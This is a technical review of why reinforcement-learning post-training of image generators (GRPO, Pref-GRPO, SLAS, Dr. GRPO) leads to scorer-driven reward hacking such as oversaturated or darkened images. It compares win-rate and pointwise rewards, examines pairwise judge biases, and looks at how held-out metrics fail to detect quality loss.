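The squared advantages of 8 images add up to 8 whether their scores differ by thousandths of a point or by whole points. The total is 7 in code that divides by $G-1$ when computing the variance. Some implementations also add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages smaller when the scores nearly tie.

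A single image can still get a large advantage. The maximum is $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 2.65 in a group of 8, and it occurs when all the other images tie and this one has a different score. The size of that difference doesn't change the advantage.

The table shows two groups with the same pattern. The gaps in the second are a hundred times as wide.

| Image | Close scores | Widely spaced scores | Advantage from either | Win rate | Advantage from win rate |
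|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.281 | 3.0 | −0.85 | 0 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.282 | 3.1 | −0.57 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.283 | 3.2 | −0.28 | 2/3 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.290 | 3.9 | 1.70 | 1 | 1.34 |

The algorithm divides both the scores and the win rates by their own standard deviations, which cancels the wider spread that Wang and colleagues count as a benefit of win rates. In this example, the standard deviation is 0.0035 for the close scores and 0.37 for the win rates, but the squared advantages add up to 4 in both cases.

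The same cancellation weakens the explanation that the HPSv2 run collapsed before the UnifiedReward run because HPSv2's scores lie closer together. The smaller spread alone could not have made its updates larger. How much of that spread came from real differences in quality could matter.

### Near-tied groups get too much weight

Dividing by $\sigma_r$ scales every $\Delta r$ within a group by the same positive number, so it changes how much the group counts relative to groups for other prompts, but not which images the update favors.

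Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, illustrate this with two groups of CLIP scores. One group scores 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390, and the other scores 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. Both groups get the same advantages. If the mean were subtracted without dividing by the standard deviation, the first group would have ten times as much influence as the second. They argue that the narrow gaps in the second group may be only noise.

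This part of the theory is sound. Suppose a scorer makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.002. If the real quality of the images in a group has a standard deviation of 0.02, the errors account for about 1% of the variance in the scores. If the standard deviation of real quality is only 0.001, they account for 80%. GRPO gives both groups the same total weight, although the scores in the second group contain little information about quality.

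*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language-model agents, proves a related lower bound on the noise in a prompt's update after division by the standard deviation. Other things being equal, the bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. The $1/\sigma_r$ reasoning applies better to noise than to score gaps, because a scorer's errors can stay the same size while the real differences between images shrink.

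Random scoring errors alone would not cause oversaturation, because they roughly cancel out over many groups. A steady drift requires a consistent bias, such as a small bonus for vivid color, which pushes the generator in the same direction in every near-tied group.

Normalization can therefore strengthen an existing bias in the scorer but not create one. He et al. likewise trace hacking to images that the reward ranks in the wrong order.

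### Win rates do not remove the problem

Converting scores to win rates preserves the order of the images and changes only the spacing between them. If the scores are already evenly spaced, the conversion does not change the advantages. Both groups in the example from Sun and colleagues are evenly spaced, so the near-tied group would still count as much as the other.

The conversion also has no effect in a group of two. Ordinary GRPO gives the higher-scoring output an advantage of 1 and the other an advantage of −1, regardless of the gap between their scores. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that pointwise scores then act purely as pairwise preferences. The conversion likewise changes nothing in a larger group with only two distinct scores, such as one in which five images score 3 and three score 4.

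Win rates do make a difference when one score is far from the rest. In a group of 8 with a consistent ranking, win rates give the best image an advantage of 1.53, whereas pointwise scores can give it up to 2.65. The lower advantage limits the damage when the scorer badly overrates an image.

Limiting outliers does not stop a consistent bias. Suppose a judge slightly prefers darker images and the eight images in a group are otherwise equal. The darkest wins all seven of its comparisons and gets a win rate of 1, the same as if it were clearly the best picture, while the lightest gets 0. Removing the division by the standard deviation wouldn't help, because win rates don't record the size of the differences, and any consistent ranking of eight images has the same standard deviation, 0.33.

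Dividing by the standard deviation does remove one useful signal. If a judge can't distinguish the images and picks winners at random, the win rates in a group of 8 will typically have a standard deviation of about 0.19, which is smaller than a clear ranking would produce. This difference could be used to detect random choices, but after normalization they have as much weight as a clear ranking.

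### The same scorer with and without win rates

In the main comparison by Wang and colleagues, the Pref-GRPO run used win rates as rewards but also used a different judge, UnifiedReward-Think. Their revised paper adds a run that changes only the reward formula. UnifiedReward still scores each image, but the rewards are win rates calculated by comparing those scores within each group. If Pref-GRPO's improvement came entirely from its judge, converting the scores to win rates should have helped little.

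It visibly reduced the drift toward dark images. Benchmark scores also rose, but much less than with the new judge. The last column of the table shows how much of the gain from pointwise scores to Pref-GRPO was achieved without changing the scorer.

| Measure | UnifiedReward scores | Win rates from those scores | Pref-GRPO | Share of gain with same scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench | 63.62 | 64.32 | 69.46 | 12% |
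| GenEval | 67.28 | 68.13 | 70.53 | 26% |
| Aesthetics | 6.31 | 6.35 | 6.52 | 19% |
| ImageReward | 1.38 | 1.39 | 1.44 | 17% |
| PickScore | 22.88 | 22.91 | 23.02 | 21% |
| UnifiedReward | 3.14 | 3.20 | 3.26 | 50% |

On UniGenBench, the conversion accounts for 0.70 of the 5.84-point gain, and the change of judge accounts for the other 5.14. The 0.70 is uncertain because the paper's two scores for untrained FLUX.1-dev differ by 0.33 and the table has only one result for each method. All six measures improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they are not independent because they all come from the same two generators.

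Wang and colleagues conclude that training becomes more stable mainly because the model fits relative preferences instead of maximizing scores, and that a dedicated pairwise judge strengthens this effect. They attribute a significant part of the instability in earlier methods to the training objective, as well as to flaws in the reward model.

The paper's conclusion is better supported for reward hacking than for prompt-following, where most of the improvement came from the judge. With the same scorer, the images darkened less. But the only evidence for this is example images, with no measurement of brightness.

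The experiment also doesn't show that inflated score differences caused the darkening. Both runs divided by the group's standard deviation, and both gave near-tied groups full weight. Converting scores to win rates changed only the spacing of the advantages, so it probably helped by limiting outliers. Perhaps the darkest image in a group often scored far above the others, and win rates reduced its influence. If so, a cap on each advantage might work as well.

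Another possibility is that win rates only slowed training, leaving the generator at an earlier stage of the same drift. The UnifiedReward scores are evidence against this, because the generator trained on win rates finished with a higher score (3.20) than the one trained directly on the scores (3.14), yet its images were less dark.

Whatever the mechanism, the conversion is easy to use. It works with any numeric reward, so it avoids the restriction to preference-based reward models that He and colleagues criticize in Pref-GRPO. Wang and colleagues recommend it to developers who have only pointwise scores. It would change little for a reward with few possible values, because most groups would contain many ties.

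### Flipping a tenth of the verdicts

Wang and colleagues also tested how well Pref-GRPO tolerates mistakes by the judge. During training, they reversed each pairwise verdict with 10% probability, which they say roughly matches how often people disagree about images. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92 and the GenEval score from 70.53 to 70.12. Both remained well above the results of the run that used UnifiedReward's pointwise scores. PickScore fell to 22.90, almost level with the pointwise run's 22.88.

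Random reversals should do limited harm, since each verdict is only a seventh of an image's win rate. If the judge's original verdicts form a consistent ranking, that ranking still accounts for about 84% of the variance in the win rates after the reversals.

The test therefore shows that Pref-GRPO tolerates random noise, but reward hacking depends on errors that point in the same direction. A more relevant test would reverse verdicts only when that favors the darker image and check whether the generator's images darken. The experiment also lacks a matching run with random errors added to pointwise scores, so it cannot show that win rates tolerate noise better than pointwise scores do.

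Corrupting a tenth of the judge's verdicts lowered the UniGenBench score by 1.54 points, more than twice the gain from converting to win rates. This is a further sign that the judge's accuracy matters.

### Hacking without near-ties or normalization

Earlier results show that reward hacking is not rare where scores have clear meanings or where training does not normalize them. It would be rare in both cases if inflated score differences were the underlying cause.

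In the *Flow-GRPO* experiments, the GenEval reward came from an object detector. A gap between two scores usually meant that one image had a requested object, number of objects or color that the other lacked, so the gap was rarely noise. Yet image quality fell sharply without a KL penalty, because the reward measured only the objects.

Ba and colleagues followed the gradients of HPSv2 and PickScore, a method that uses no groups and does not divide by a standard deviation. The look of the images still changed, so the scorers' preferences were enough to cause this.

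Other parts of the training algorithm can also contribute to reward hacking. *GRPO-Guard* corrects the probability ratios that GRPO clips, without changing the reward or the advantage formula. In a 480-step ablation study on text rendering, removing only the downward bias in the ratios significantly reduced the decline in image quality. Also making the ratios vary equally across denoising steps reduced the decline further, but the reward rose slightly more slowly.

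*NormGuard* (2026) offers a rival explanation for oversaturation. It reports that reinforcement learning consistently increases the magnitude of the velocities that flow models predict, and links this growth to measurable excess energy in the brightness and color of the finished images. Scaling the velocities uniformly had no stable effect on the reward, which suggests that the growth is a side effect of training rather than something the reward favors. Penalizing this growth improved visual quality across several generators, training methods and rewards.

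Inflated score differences could explain part of the vivid look of images from the generator trained with HPSv2, even if the scorer's bias were small. It is less clear how they would explain the dark images that resulted from training with UnifiedReward. The same generator developed different looks with different scorers, so the scorer must still influence how the images change.

### Dropping or pooling the standard deviation

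The most direct way to avoid giving near-tied groups too much weight is to change the division by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this for language models in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, before Pref-GRPO appeared. They noted that GRPO gives extra weight to very easy or very hard questions, because nearly all the answers to them receive the same reward. Their method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

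For answers marked 1 or 0, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers. If 4 of 8 answers are correct, it is 0.5. If only 1 is correct, it is 0.33, so dividing by it enlarges the gaps in that group about 1.5 times as much as in the first. Liu, Chen and colleagues also removed a separate adjustment for the length of answers. The model kept its accuracy and wrote fewer needlessly long wrong answers, but the experiment did not test reward hacking, since a rule checked the answers.

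Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe these methods as different ways of handling the standard deviation of a group's rewards. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. DAPO's rule would do little for a scorer like HPSv2, which gave no ties in the 202 image pairs that Hong and colleagues tested. Near-tied groups would still be kept and receive full weight. Xu and colleagues' filter, which requires a minimum range of scores, is better suited to image scorers.

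Removing the division seems to matter little when the rewards are exact. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on school math problems. After 80 steps, two Dr. GRPO runs reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. The difference was no larger than the variation between runs.

A learned reward model is a closer parallel to image scoring because its small score gaps may be errors. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the division because it amplifies noise in fine-grained rewards, and found that this improved the quality and diversity of a language model's answers. The relevant evidence is their test of the division on its own, since their full method also multiplies each reward by a measure of how much an answer differs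 from the others.

There are also reasons to keep the division by the standard deviation. Scores from HPSv2 differ by thousandths and scores from UnifiedReward by tenths, so without any division the same learning rate could be far too low for one and too high for the other. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a way to adapt the update size to each prompt. It also describes a compromise that keeps the division but draws each prompt with a probability proportional to its standard deviation. Each draw has the same weight, but a prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5 would be drawn five times as often as one with 0.1, so the prompt with clearer differences would have five times as much influence overall.

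A simpler method is to subtract each group's own mean, then divide all the results by one standard deviation pooled across the whole batch. This keeps updates at a manageable size and gives groups with nearly tied scores little influence. According to Liu, Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning methods usually normalize across a batch, whereas GRPO normalizes for each question.

Sun and colleagues applied pooling to image generation, but they also changed the shape of the advantages. They first considered the best small change $\delta\pi$ to the generator's current probabilities $\pi_0$, given a cost of $(\delta\pi)^2/(2\eta\,\pi_0)$ for each image, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The gain from the change is $\Delta r\,\delta\pi$. Setting the derivative of gain minus cost to zero gives

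$$\delta\pi = \eta\,\pi_0\,\Delta r$$

The change is proportional to the distance from the group's mean. They considered this too weak a separation between real differences and noise, so they divided the cost by $|\Delta r|^{\gamma}$, which makes large changes cheaper for images far from the mean. The advantage then becomes

$$\tilde{A}_i=\mathrm{sign}(\Delta r_i)\,|\Delta r_i|^{1+\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, super-linear advantage shaping (SLAS) gives an image ten times as far from the mean a hundred times the advantage. It therefore increases the influence of outliers, which win rates reduce. In the first table above, image D is twice as far from the mean as A, so its advantage would be four times as large under SLAS, while win rates give the two images advantages of equal size. SLAS should work better if large score gaps are usually real, and win rates if they are often mistakes.

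Sun and colleagues compared SLAS with DanceGRPO, a method similar to Flow-GRPO. The reward for both was a weighted sum of HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. UniGenBench++ is a later version of UniGenBench with separate sets of short and long prompts.

| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | UniGenBench++, short prompts | Style, short prompts | UniGenBench++, long prompts | Style, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.66 | 61.08 | 86.20 | 69.22 | 90.37 |
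| DanceGRPO | 0.54 | 60.64 | 76.30 | 65.72 | 79.24 |
| SLAS | 0.67 | 62.60 | 82.30 | 68.32 | 83.55 |

SLAS prevented the drop in GenEval score and more than halved the drop in style score on short prompts, while raising both training rewards higher than DanceGRPO did. In the example images, DanceGRPO exaggerated contrast and stylization more than SLAS did. But style scores still fell with SLAS, and the text-rendering score on short prompts dropped from 37.64 to 28.16 with both methods.

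These results make it more plausible that the weight given to near-tied groups contributes to reward hacking in image generators. But SLAS changes both the divisor and the shape of the advantages, and no run tests either change alone, so the results don't settle the matter. He et al. omitted the division in their run with a uniform KL penalty, but the rewards in that run checked only objects or text, and the penalty was strong.

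The missing experiment is to train FLUX.1-dev on UnifiedReward's pointwise scores, subtracting each group's mean but not dividing by its standard deviation. Researchers would have to adjust the learning rate, or use a single divisor for all prompts, to keep the average update as large as in the original run, since smaller updates would delay any drift. They could then compare the brightness of images from the two runs at equal reward scores. If the darkening largely disappeared, the extra weight of near-tied groups would be its main cause. If the images became just as dark, the cause would more likely be UnifiedReward's own preference for dark images.

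## Whether a judge should see one image or two

When Wang and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's scores to win rates, they obtained only a small part of Pref-GRPO's gain in prompt-following. The rest came when they switched to UnifiedReward-Think, a judge that sees two images together and picks one. The new judge may have done better because it saw both images, or for another reason, such as its written reasoning.

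### Ratings or choices as training data

An experiment by Xu and colleagues seems to settle the matter in favor of judging one image at a time. For Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, they fine-tuned two reward models with the same vision-language architecture, one on human ratings of single images and the other on human choices between two images. Both sets of annotations used images from the same pool of recent generators and focused on aesthetic quality and texture. Training the generator with the rating-based reward model produced finer texture and fewer artifacts than training it with the choice-based one. They attribute the difference to ratings recording how good an image is, rather than only which of two is better.

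However, both reward models scored images singly during reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not test win rates. Its evidence on how to train a pointwise scorer is also thin, because Xu and colleagues show images for three prompts (an autumn hillside, a lighthouse at dawn and a doctor in a clinic) and give no measurements. The annotators who rated images had a list of specific faults to look for, while those who chose between images followed a list of priorities (match with the prompt first, then structural distortion, texture and aesthetic appeal). The cleaner images could therefore reflect the list of faults and not the rating format. The prompts for the rated images also came from portrait photographs, and Xu and colleagues do not mention this source for the compared images.

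### Verdicts that change with the order

The verdict of a judge that sees two images can depend on which image comes first, a mistake that a scorer of single images cannot make. Bai and colleagues tested three general vision-language models by showing them each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted a verdict as consistent if the model picked the same image both times. The average accuracies match those the paper gives for image editing, so the pairs were evidently edited images, not images generated from text.

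| Judge | Average accuracy (%) | Verdict changed with the order (%) | Accuracy on consistent pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4 | 54.7 | 53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0 | 44.1 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8 | 25.5 | 71 |

The last column follows from the other two. If a verdict changes with the order, exactly one of the two answers is right, so these pairs always contribute an accuracy of 50%. With average accuracy $a$ and a share $s$ of changed verdicts, the accuracy on the remaining pairs is

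$$\frac{a - s/2}{1-s}$$

Qwen3.5-9B changed its verdict on 54.7% of pairs, but random guessing would change it on 50%. The model was close to guessing on this task, and even its consistent verdicts were right only 53% of the time. The other two models were equally accurate when they were consistent, so the larger one had the higher average only because it changed its verdict less often. All three are general models that were not specially trained to compare images. UnifiedReward-Think was, and may be more consistent.

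Models show the same weakness on other tasks with several images. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models that are now old, comparing each model's answers under the best and worst placement of the images. The answers differed on nearly 30% of examples for most open models and about 25% for GPT-4o.

Bai and colleagues warn that inconsistent verdicts could give the generator contradictory rewards for the same pair. This would slow training, but it probably wouldn't cause reward hacking as long as an image's position is unrelated to its content. For example, if a judge always picks the first image, and each image in a group of 8 appears before those with higher numbers, image 1 wins all seven of its comparisons and image 8 wins none. These win rates are as widely spread as those from a real ranking, but the updates cancel out over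 many groups because the numbering is arbitrary. The generator would learn nothing from this judge and would not drift toward dark or vivid pictures.

Showing each pair in both orders, and giving each image half a win when the verdicts disagree, would remove most of any order bias. Wang and colleagues apparently showed the judge each pair in one order only, although they define the win rate over ordered pairs, which suggests both. With four groups of 8 images, a training step made 112 requests to the judge, or 28 per group, which is the number of pairs when each is counted once. Using both orders would have taken 224 requests. The 480 requests for four groups of 16 fit the same pattern. Any order bias would therefore have stayed in the verdicts.

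### Appealing but irrelevant features

A bias toward something the generator can control is more dangerous than a bias toward one position, and swapping the order of the images does not remove it. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found that such biases were stronger when language models judged texts by comparing them.

Tripathi and colleagues used four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters as judges. In the pairwise format, a judge compared two answers in both orders and could declare a tie. In the pointwise format, it scored each answer from 1 to 7. They first recorded which answer won, then had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style without changing its content. The rewriting reversed about 35% of the pairwise verdicts but only about 9% of the pointwise ones.

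Another test used answers of equal quality, both of which followed all three of the task's formatting instructions, as software could check. When the judges scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but when they saw the answers together, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7%. Style was the main remaining difference, and it often decided the verdict even though the judges were told to consider only the formatting. Assertive wording also helped answers that broke one or two of the instructions. It sharply reduced the accuracy of pairwise verdicts but barely changed the accuracy of scores.

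The result may not carry over fully to GRPO. Scores were robust to the change of style partly because the scale was coarse. An 85% tie rate suggests that the judges' scores were effectively whole numbers, so a slight bias toward assertive answers usually had no effect. Image scorers such as HPSv2 give fine-grained scores that almost never tie, and GRPO gives a near-tied group as much weight as any other, so a pointwise scorer with a slight bias can rank a group of similar images much as a biased pairwise judge would.

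Unlike the text experiments, the available image experiments favor pairwise judging. FLUX.1-dev drifted toward dark pictures when Wang and colleagues trained it on UnifiedReward's scores, but not when they used pairwise verdicts. Vivid color may not sway an image judge the way assertive wording sways a text judge. Still, the text experiments are a reason to doubt that comparing two images protects a judge from bias.

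### Finer distinctions

The best argument for showing two images is accuracy. Bai and colleagues report results for Qwen3.5-9B on image generation in both formats, although their own method scores one image at a time. In the one-image rows of their table, ties count as half correct.

| Judge | Images seen at once | GenAI-T2I (%) | MMRB2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | two | 66.1 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | one | 54.6 | 53.5 |
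| Thinking Reward Model | one | 68.4 | 63.9 |

The untrained model was about 11 points more accurate when it saw both images than when it saw one. Ties explain part of the difference, since it gave equal scores to more than half of the MMRB2 pairs when it scored each image separately. But even on the untied pairs, its accuracy was only 59.4%. Training it into the Thinking Reward Model raised its one-image accuracy to about the level the untrained model reached with both images. A developer without much annotated data would therefore gain more from the pairwise format than one who can train a good scorer.

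Song and colleagues found a similarly small gap between a pairwise judge and a pointwise scorer of text, both trained from the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same human comparisons. The pairwise judge averaged 77.7% on two benchmarks and the scorer 77.1%, though each led by several points on one of them.

A weak judge is still weak when it compares two images. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B reached 57.6% on the image-generation part of MMRB2 by comparing pairs, slightly less than the pointwise scorers UnifiedReward and HPSv3. GPT-5 reached 70.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 75.1%. In the paper's method, a model writes criteria that explain human choices in a few sample pairs, and the judge receives these criteria. This raised the accuracy of the three judges by 3.8 to 5.1 points and, according to the paper, reduced their order bias.

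Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *ReinDriveGen*, compared the two formats with closely matched reward models. They train a generator to make videos of rare driving situations, such as a car spinning in place. Vehicles often come out distorted in these videos, so the reward models judge pictures of individual vehicles cropped from the frames. Both reward models use the same image encoder, DINOv3. The pointwise model turns the encoding of one crop into a score between 0 and 1. The pairwise model feeds the encodings $z_1$ and $z_2$ of two crops into a small network $h$, once in each order:

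$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(h(z_1,z_2)-h(z_2,z_1))/2}}$$

Swapping the crops changes $P$ to $1-P$, so the verdict can't depend on the order.

On test pairs, the pairwise model was right 95% of the time and the pointwise model 91%. The pairs were well suited to comparison because both crops showed the same vehicle in the same frame. The pairs had no human judgments. Zhang and colleagues made the worse crop by giving the generator less information about the scene, and often added stronger blur or distortion.

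The pointwise model also had an avoidable disadvantage. Its training used the Bradley–Terry formula with scores between 0 and 1. Two such scores can differ by at most 1, so the formula can never give the better crop more than a 73% chance of winning. The loss therefore keeps pushing the scores toward 0 and 1, which resembles the score polarization that Bai and colleagues saw.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the video generator on five unusual scenarios, for 200 steps with each reward. Training on pointwise scores brought little improvement and sometimes caused artifacts, while training on the pairwise model's win rates gave vehicles better shapes, textures and lighting. They show these results only in example frames. The runs also differed in the judge and the reward formula, so the benefit could come from either.

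Their method addresses the reluctance to declare ties, which Tripathi and colleagues found, by counting a win for a crop only if the model gives it more than an 85% chance of being better. If no crop in a group is clearly better than another, they all get a win rate of zero, so slight preferences have no influence.

### What win rates leave out

Pairwise comparisons produce a winner even when every image in the group is bad. If all eight pictures of a violinist show a hand with six fingers, the one with the best lighting may win every comparison, and the update will then make that image more likely. Pointwise scores don't necessarily prevent this, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and so also discards the overall level. But the developer can still use the scores in other ways, such as skipping groups in which no image scores above 2 out of 5, or checking whether the average is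 rising.

A group's average win rate can't show whether the generator is improving, because if every comparison has a winner, the average stays at 0.5 throughout training. Zhang and colleagues therefore tracked progress separately. Every five steps, they made one video with the original generator and one with the current generator, using the same random seed, and had the pairwise model compare the vehicles. An average probability of 0.5 meant no change, and higher values meant that the model rated the new vehicles higher.

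Unlike separate scores, pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, where a judge prefers image A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen when the judge compares images on three qualities and picks the one that is better on at least two of them.

| Image | Prompt match | Beauty | Structure | Total | Advantage from total | Win rate | Advantage from win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0 |
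| B | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 | −1.41 | 0.5 | 0 |

A beats B on prompt match and structure, B beats C on prompt match and beauty, and C beats A on beauty and structure. Each image wins once, so every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group. Yet C hardly shows what the prompt asked for, and using the total scores as rewards would have made the generator less likely to produce it.

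Tripathi and colleagues found such cycles in 10.8% of text samples judged by an 8-billion-parameter language model and 7.6% of those judged by a 70-billion-parameter one, after varying the order of the answers to limit order bias. In a group of 8 images, a three-image cycle affects only some of the comparisons, so the images can still be ranked, though less clearly.

### The cost of comparisons

Wang and colleagues measured how long the reward model took in each training step. They ran it on four dedicated GPUs and processed many requests at once.

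| Images per group | Requests, pointwise | Time, pointwise | Requests, pairwise | Time, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 3 s | 112 | 7 s |
| 12 | – | – | 264 | 14 s |
| 16 | 64 | 5 s | 480 | 22 s |

For groups of 8, comparisons added 4 seconds per step, which Wang and colleagues consider modest for the benefit. Doubling the group size to 16 roughly tripled the pairwise time. Groups of 24, which Liu and colleagues used for Flow-GRPO, would need 1,104 requests, taking about 50 seconds at the speed measured for groups of 16. Judging each pair in both orders would double the number of requests.

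The compute needed for pairwise comparison depends heavily on the judge's design. In *ReinDriveGen*, the large encoder processes each crop only once, and only the small network $h$ runs for every pair. UnifiedReward-Think has to process both images and generate its reasoning for each comparison.

Developers can also make fewer comparisons. The method in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* generates only two images per prompt, and the judge compares them once. The winner gets a fixed positive advantage and the loser a fixed negative one, with no division by a standard deviation. Training FLUX.1-dev this way raised its GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.80, although the prompts and the judge differed from those in Pref-GRPO. For larger groups, a knockout tournament or comparing each image with one reference image reduces the number of calls to the judge, but Bai and colleagues point out that an image's reward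 then depends on which images it is compared with.

The same amount of computation could instead be used to score each image several times. Comparing every pair in a group of 8 images takes 28 calls, enough to score each image three times. Song and colleagues tried something similar when training a language model. Their pointwise scorer took 210 seconds per training step, compared with 560 for RM-R1, a pairwise judge. Training with one score per answer raised the language model's accuracy on a set of exam questions from 47.9% to 54.0%. Averaging four scores per answer took about as much computation as the pairwise judges and raised accuracy to 56.6%, overtaking the model trained with RM-R1.

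## How to tell whether reward hacking has stopped

Wang and colleagues checked their generators with three scorers they had not used as rewards: PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetics predictor. After the HPSv2 run, the images were severely oversaturated, but PickScore had risen from 22.42 to 22.62, ImageReward from 1.27 to 1.34 and the aesthetics score from 6.13 to 6.20. A developer who watched only these held-out metrics would have thought the images were improving.

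Showing that a method prevents reward hacking requires a measure that gets worse when the images get worse. Many papers rely on these three measures, which did not get worse when the images did.

### When held-out scorers fail

PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetics predictor are all built on CLIP, so none of them can penalize a defect much if it barely changes CLIP's embeddings. ImageReward uses a different encoder, but it was also trained on people's preferences among generated images, which are a likely source of the bias toward vivid color. *AutoRubric-T2I* lists brightness, contrast and saturation among the features that a generator can exploit in such scorers.

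HPS and the aesthetics predictor share another weakness. When Hong and colleagues tested them on pairs of clean and malformed images, neither did better than chance. MANIQA, a model built specifically to rate image quality, did worst, giving the malformed image the higher score in 122 of the 202 pairs.

However, held-out scorers don't always rise together. When Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on HPS, the aesthetics score rose, but PickScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent upward trend. A gap like this is a useful warning of reward hacking, but its absence is only weak evidence that the hacking has stopped.

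These scorers are more reliable when the training reward is of a different kind. *GRPO-Guard* combines three of them into one quality score. It divides the trained generator's HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores by the original generator's and averages the results:

$$Q = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{\mathrm{HPSv2}}{\mathrm{HPSv2}_0}+\frac{\mathrm{ImageReward}}{\mathrm{ImageReward}_0}+\frac{\mathrm{UnifiedReward}}{\mathrm{UnifiedReward}_0}\right)$$

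The subscript 0 marks the original generator, whose composite score is therefore 1. The table shows ordinary Flow-GRPO runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, without the paper's corrected clipping.

| Training reward | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 0.293 | 1.06 | 3.31 | 1.00 |
| GenEval | 20.4 | 0.236 | 0.85 | 3.05 | 0.84 |
| Text accuracy | 20.8 | 0.274 | 0.82 | 3.07 | 0.88 |
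| PickScore | 23.1 | 0.329 | 1.40 | 3.46 | 1.16 |

The GenEval and text accuracy rewards measure only objects and lettering, respectively, so the generator can neglect everything else, and the preference scorers detected the resulting loss of quality. In the text run, lettering gradually filled the images while the scenes lost detail and variety. The PickScore run also clearly showed hacking, with distorted bodies and nearly identical faces, yet its composite score rose by 16%. The composite therefore missed the hacking in the run most like the HPSv2 run, since both used a preference scorer as the reward.

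The size of a change in the composite is also hard to interpret. In the paper, FLUX.1-dev's images developed visible horizontal and vertical stripes during DanceGRPO training, but the composite fell only to 0.88 with the GenEval reward and 0.96 with the text reward. The formula also divides by ImageReward scores, which have an arbitrary zero point. Adding 1 to every score would not change the ranking of the images, but it would lower the composite for the PickScore run from 1.16 to 1.11.

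*GRPO-Guard* uses only PickScore to track quality during the GenEval and text runs. That is reasonable for those rewards, because PickScore fell in both runs. But PickScore was higher at the end of the HPSv2 run than at the start, so a developer who had used it to decide when to stop that run might never have stopped.

### Vision-language models as judges

Instead of using a preference scorer, UniGenBench has Gemini 2.5 Pro check whether images meet each prompt's requirements. When Wang and colleagues validated this on 400 judgments, Gemini matched the human majority on 83% of them, while agreement among the people was 92%.

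Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.66 implies a chance rate of about 50%, so Gemini's agreement was about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect. Agreement was highest on style (90%) and lowest on logical reasoning and on prompts that combine several concepts (79% each). A single set of verdicts on the 40 items in a category could not produce 79%, so the category figures may be averages over repeated runs or contain small errors.

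An error rate of 17% does not make the benchmark useless for comparing generators. Suppose Gemini is wrong equally often about requirements that an image meets and ones that it misses. A generator that meets a share $p$ of the requirements would then score

$$0.83\,p + 0.17\,(1-p) = 0.17 + 0.66\,p$$

Errors of this kind shrink the differences between generators without changing their order, so Pref-GRPO's measured lead of 5.84 points over the run trained on UnifiedReward's scores would correspond to a true lead of about 8.8 points. But the ranking could be wrong if Gemini's errors favored one generator's visual style. The validation used images from models of varying strength, and Wang and colleagues do not report Gemini's accuracy separately for images from hacked generators.

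The greater limitation is that UniGenBench's judge checks only what the prompt requested, so the benchmark did not detect that images became darker during training with UnifiedReward. Its scores are good evidence of whether images still follow the prompt, but weak evidence of changes in color or overall style.

Asking a vision-language model which image is better would cover more kinds of damage but be less reliable. Bai and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro matched human preferences 70.5% of the time on the image-generation part of MMRB2 and Gemini 3 Pro 74.4%, compared with 59.8% for UnifiedReward and 60.2% for HPSv3. A strong general model is therefore probably a better check than another specialized scorer, though it could still share some of the scorers' biases.

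A judge related to the reward model is a weaker check than an independent one. UnifiedReward, one of the four quality metrics for Pref-GRPO, is related to the judge used in training, and Wang and colleagues describe only the other three as independent. But those three also rose as the HPSv2 run went wrong, so the example images remain better evidence that Pref-GRPO reduced hacking.

### What human comparisons can show

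People can notice defects that metrics weren't designed to detect. For *GRPO-Guard*, evaluators compared 100 pairs of images from generators trained with and without the corrected clipping, on the GenEval and text tasks. They judged image quality, match with the prompt and overall quality. According to the paper's supplement, the corrected method was clearly better on image quality and overall.

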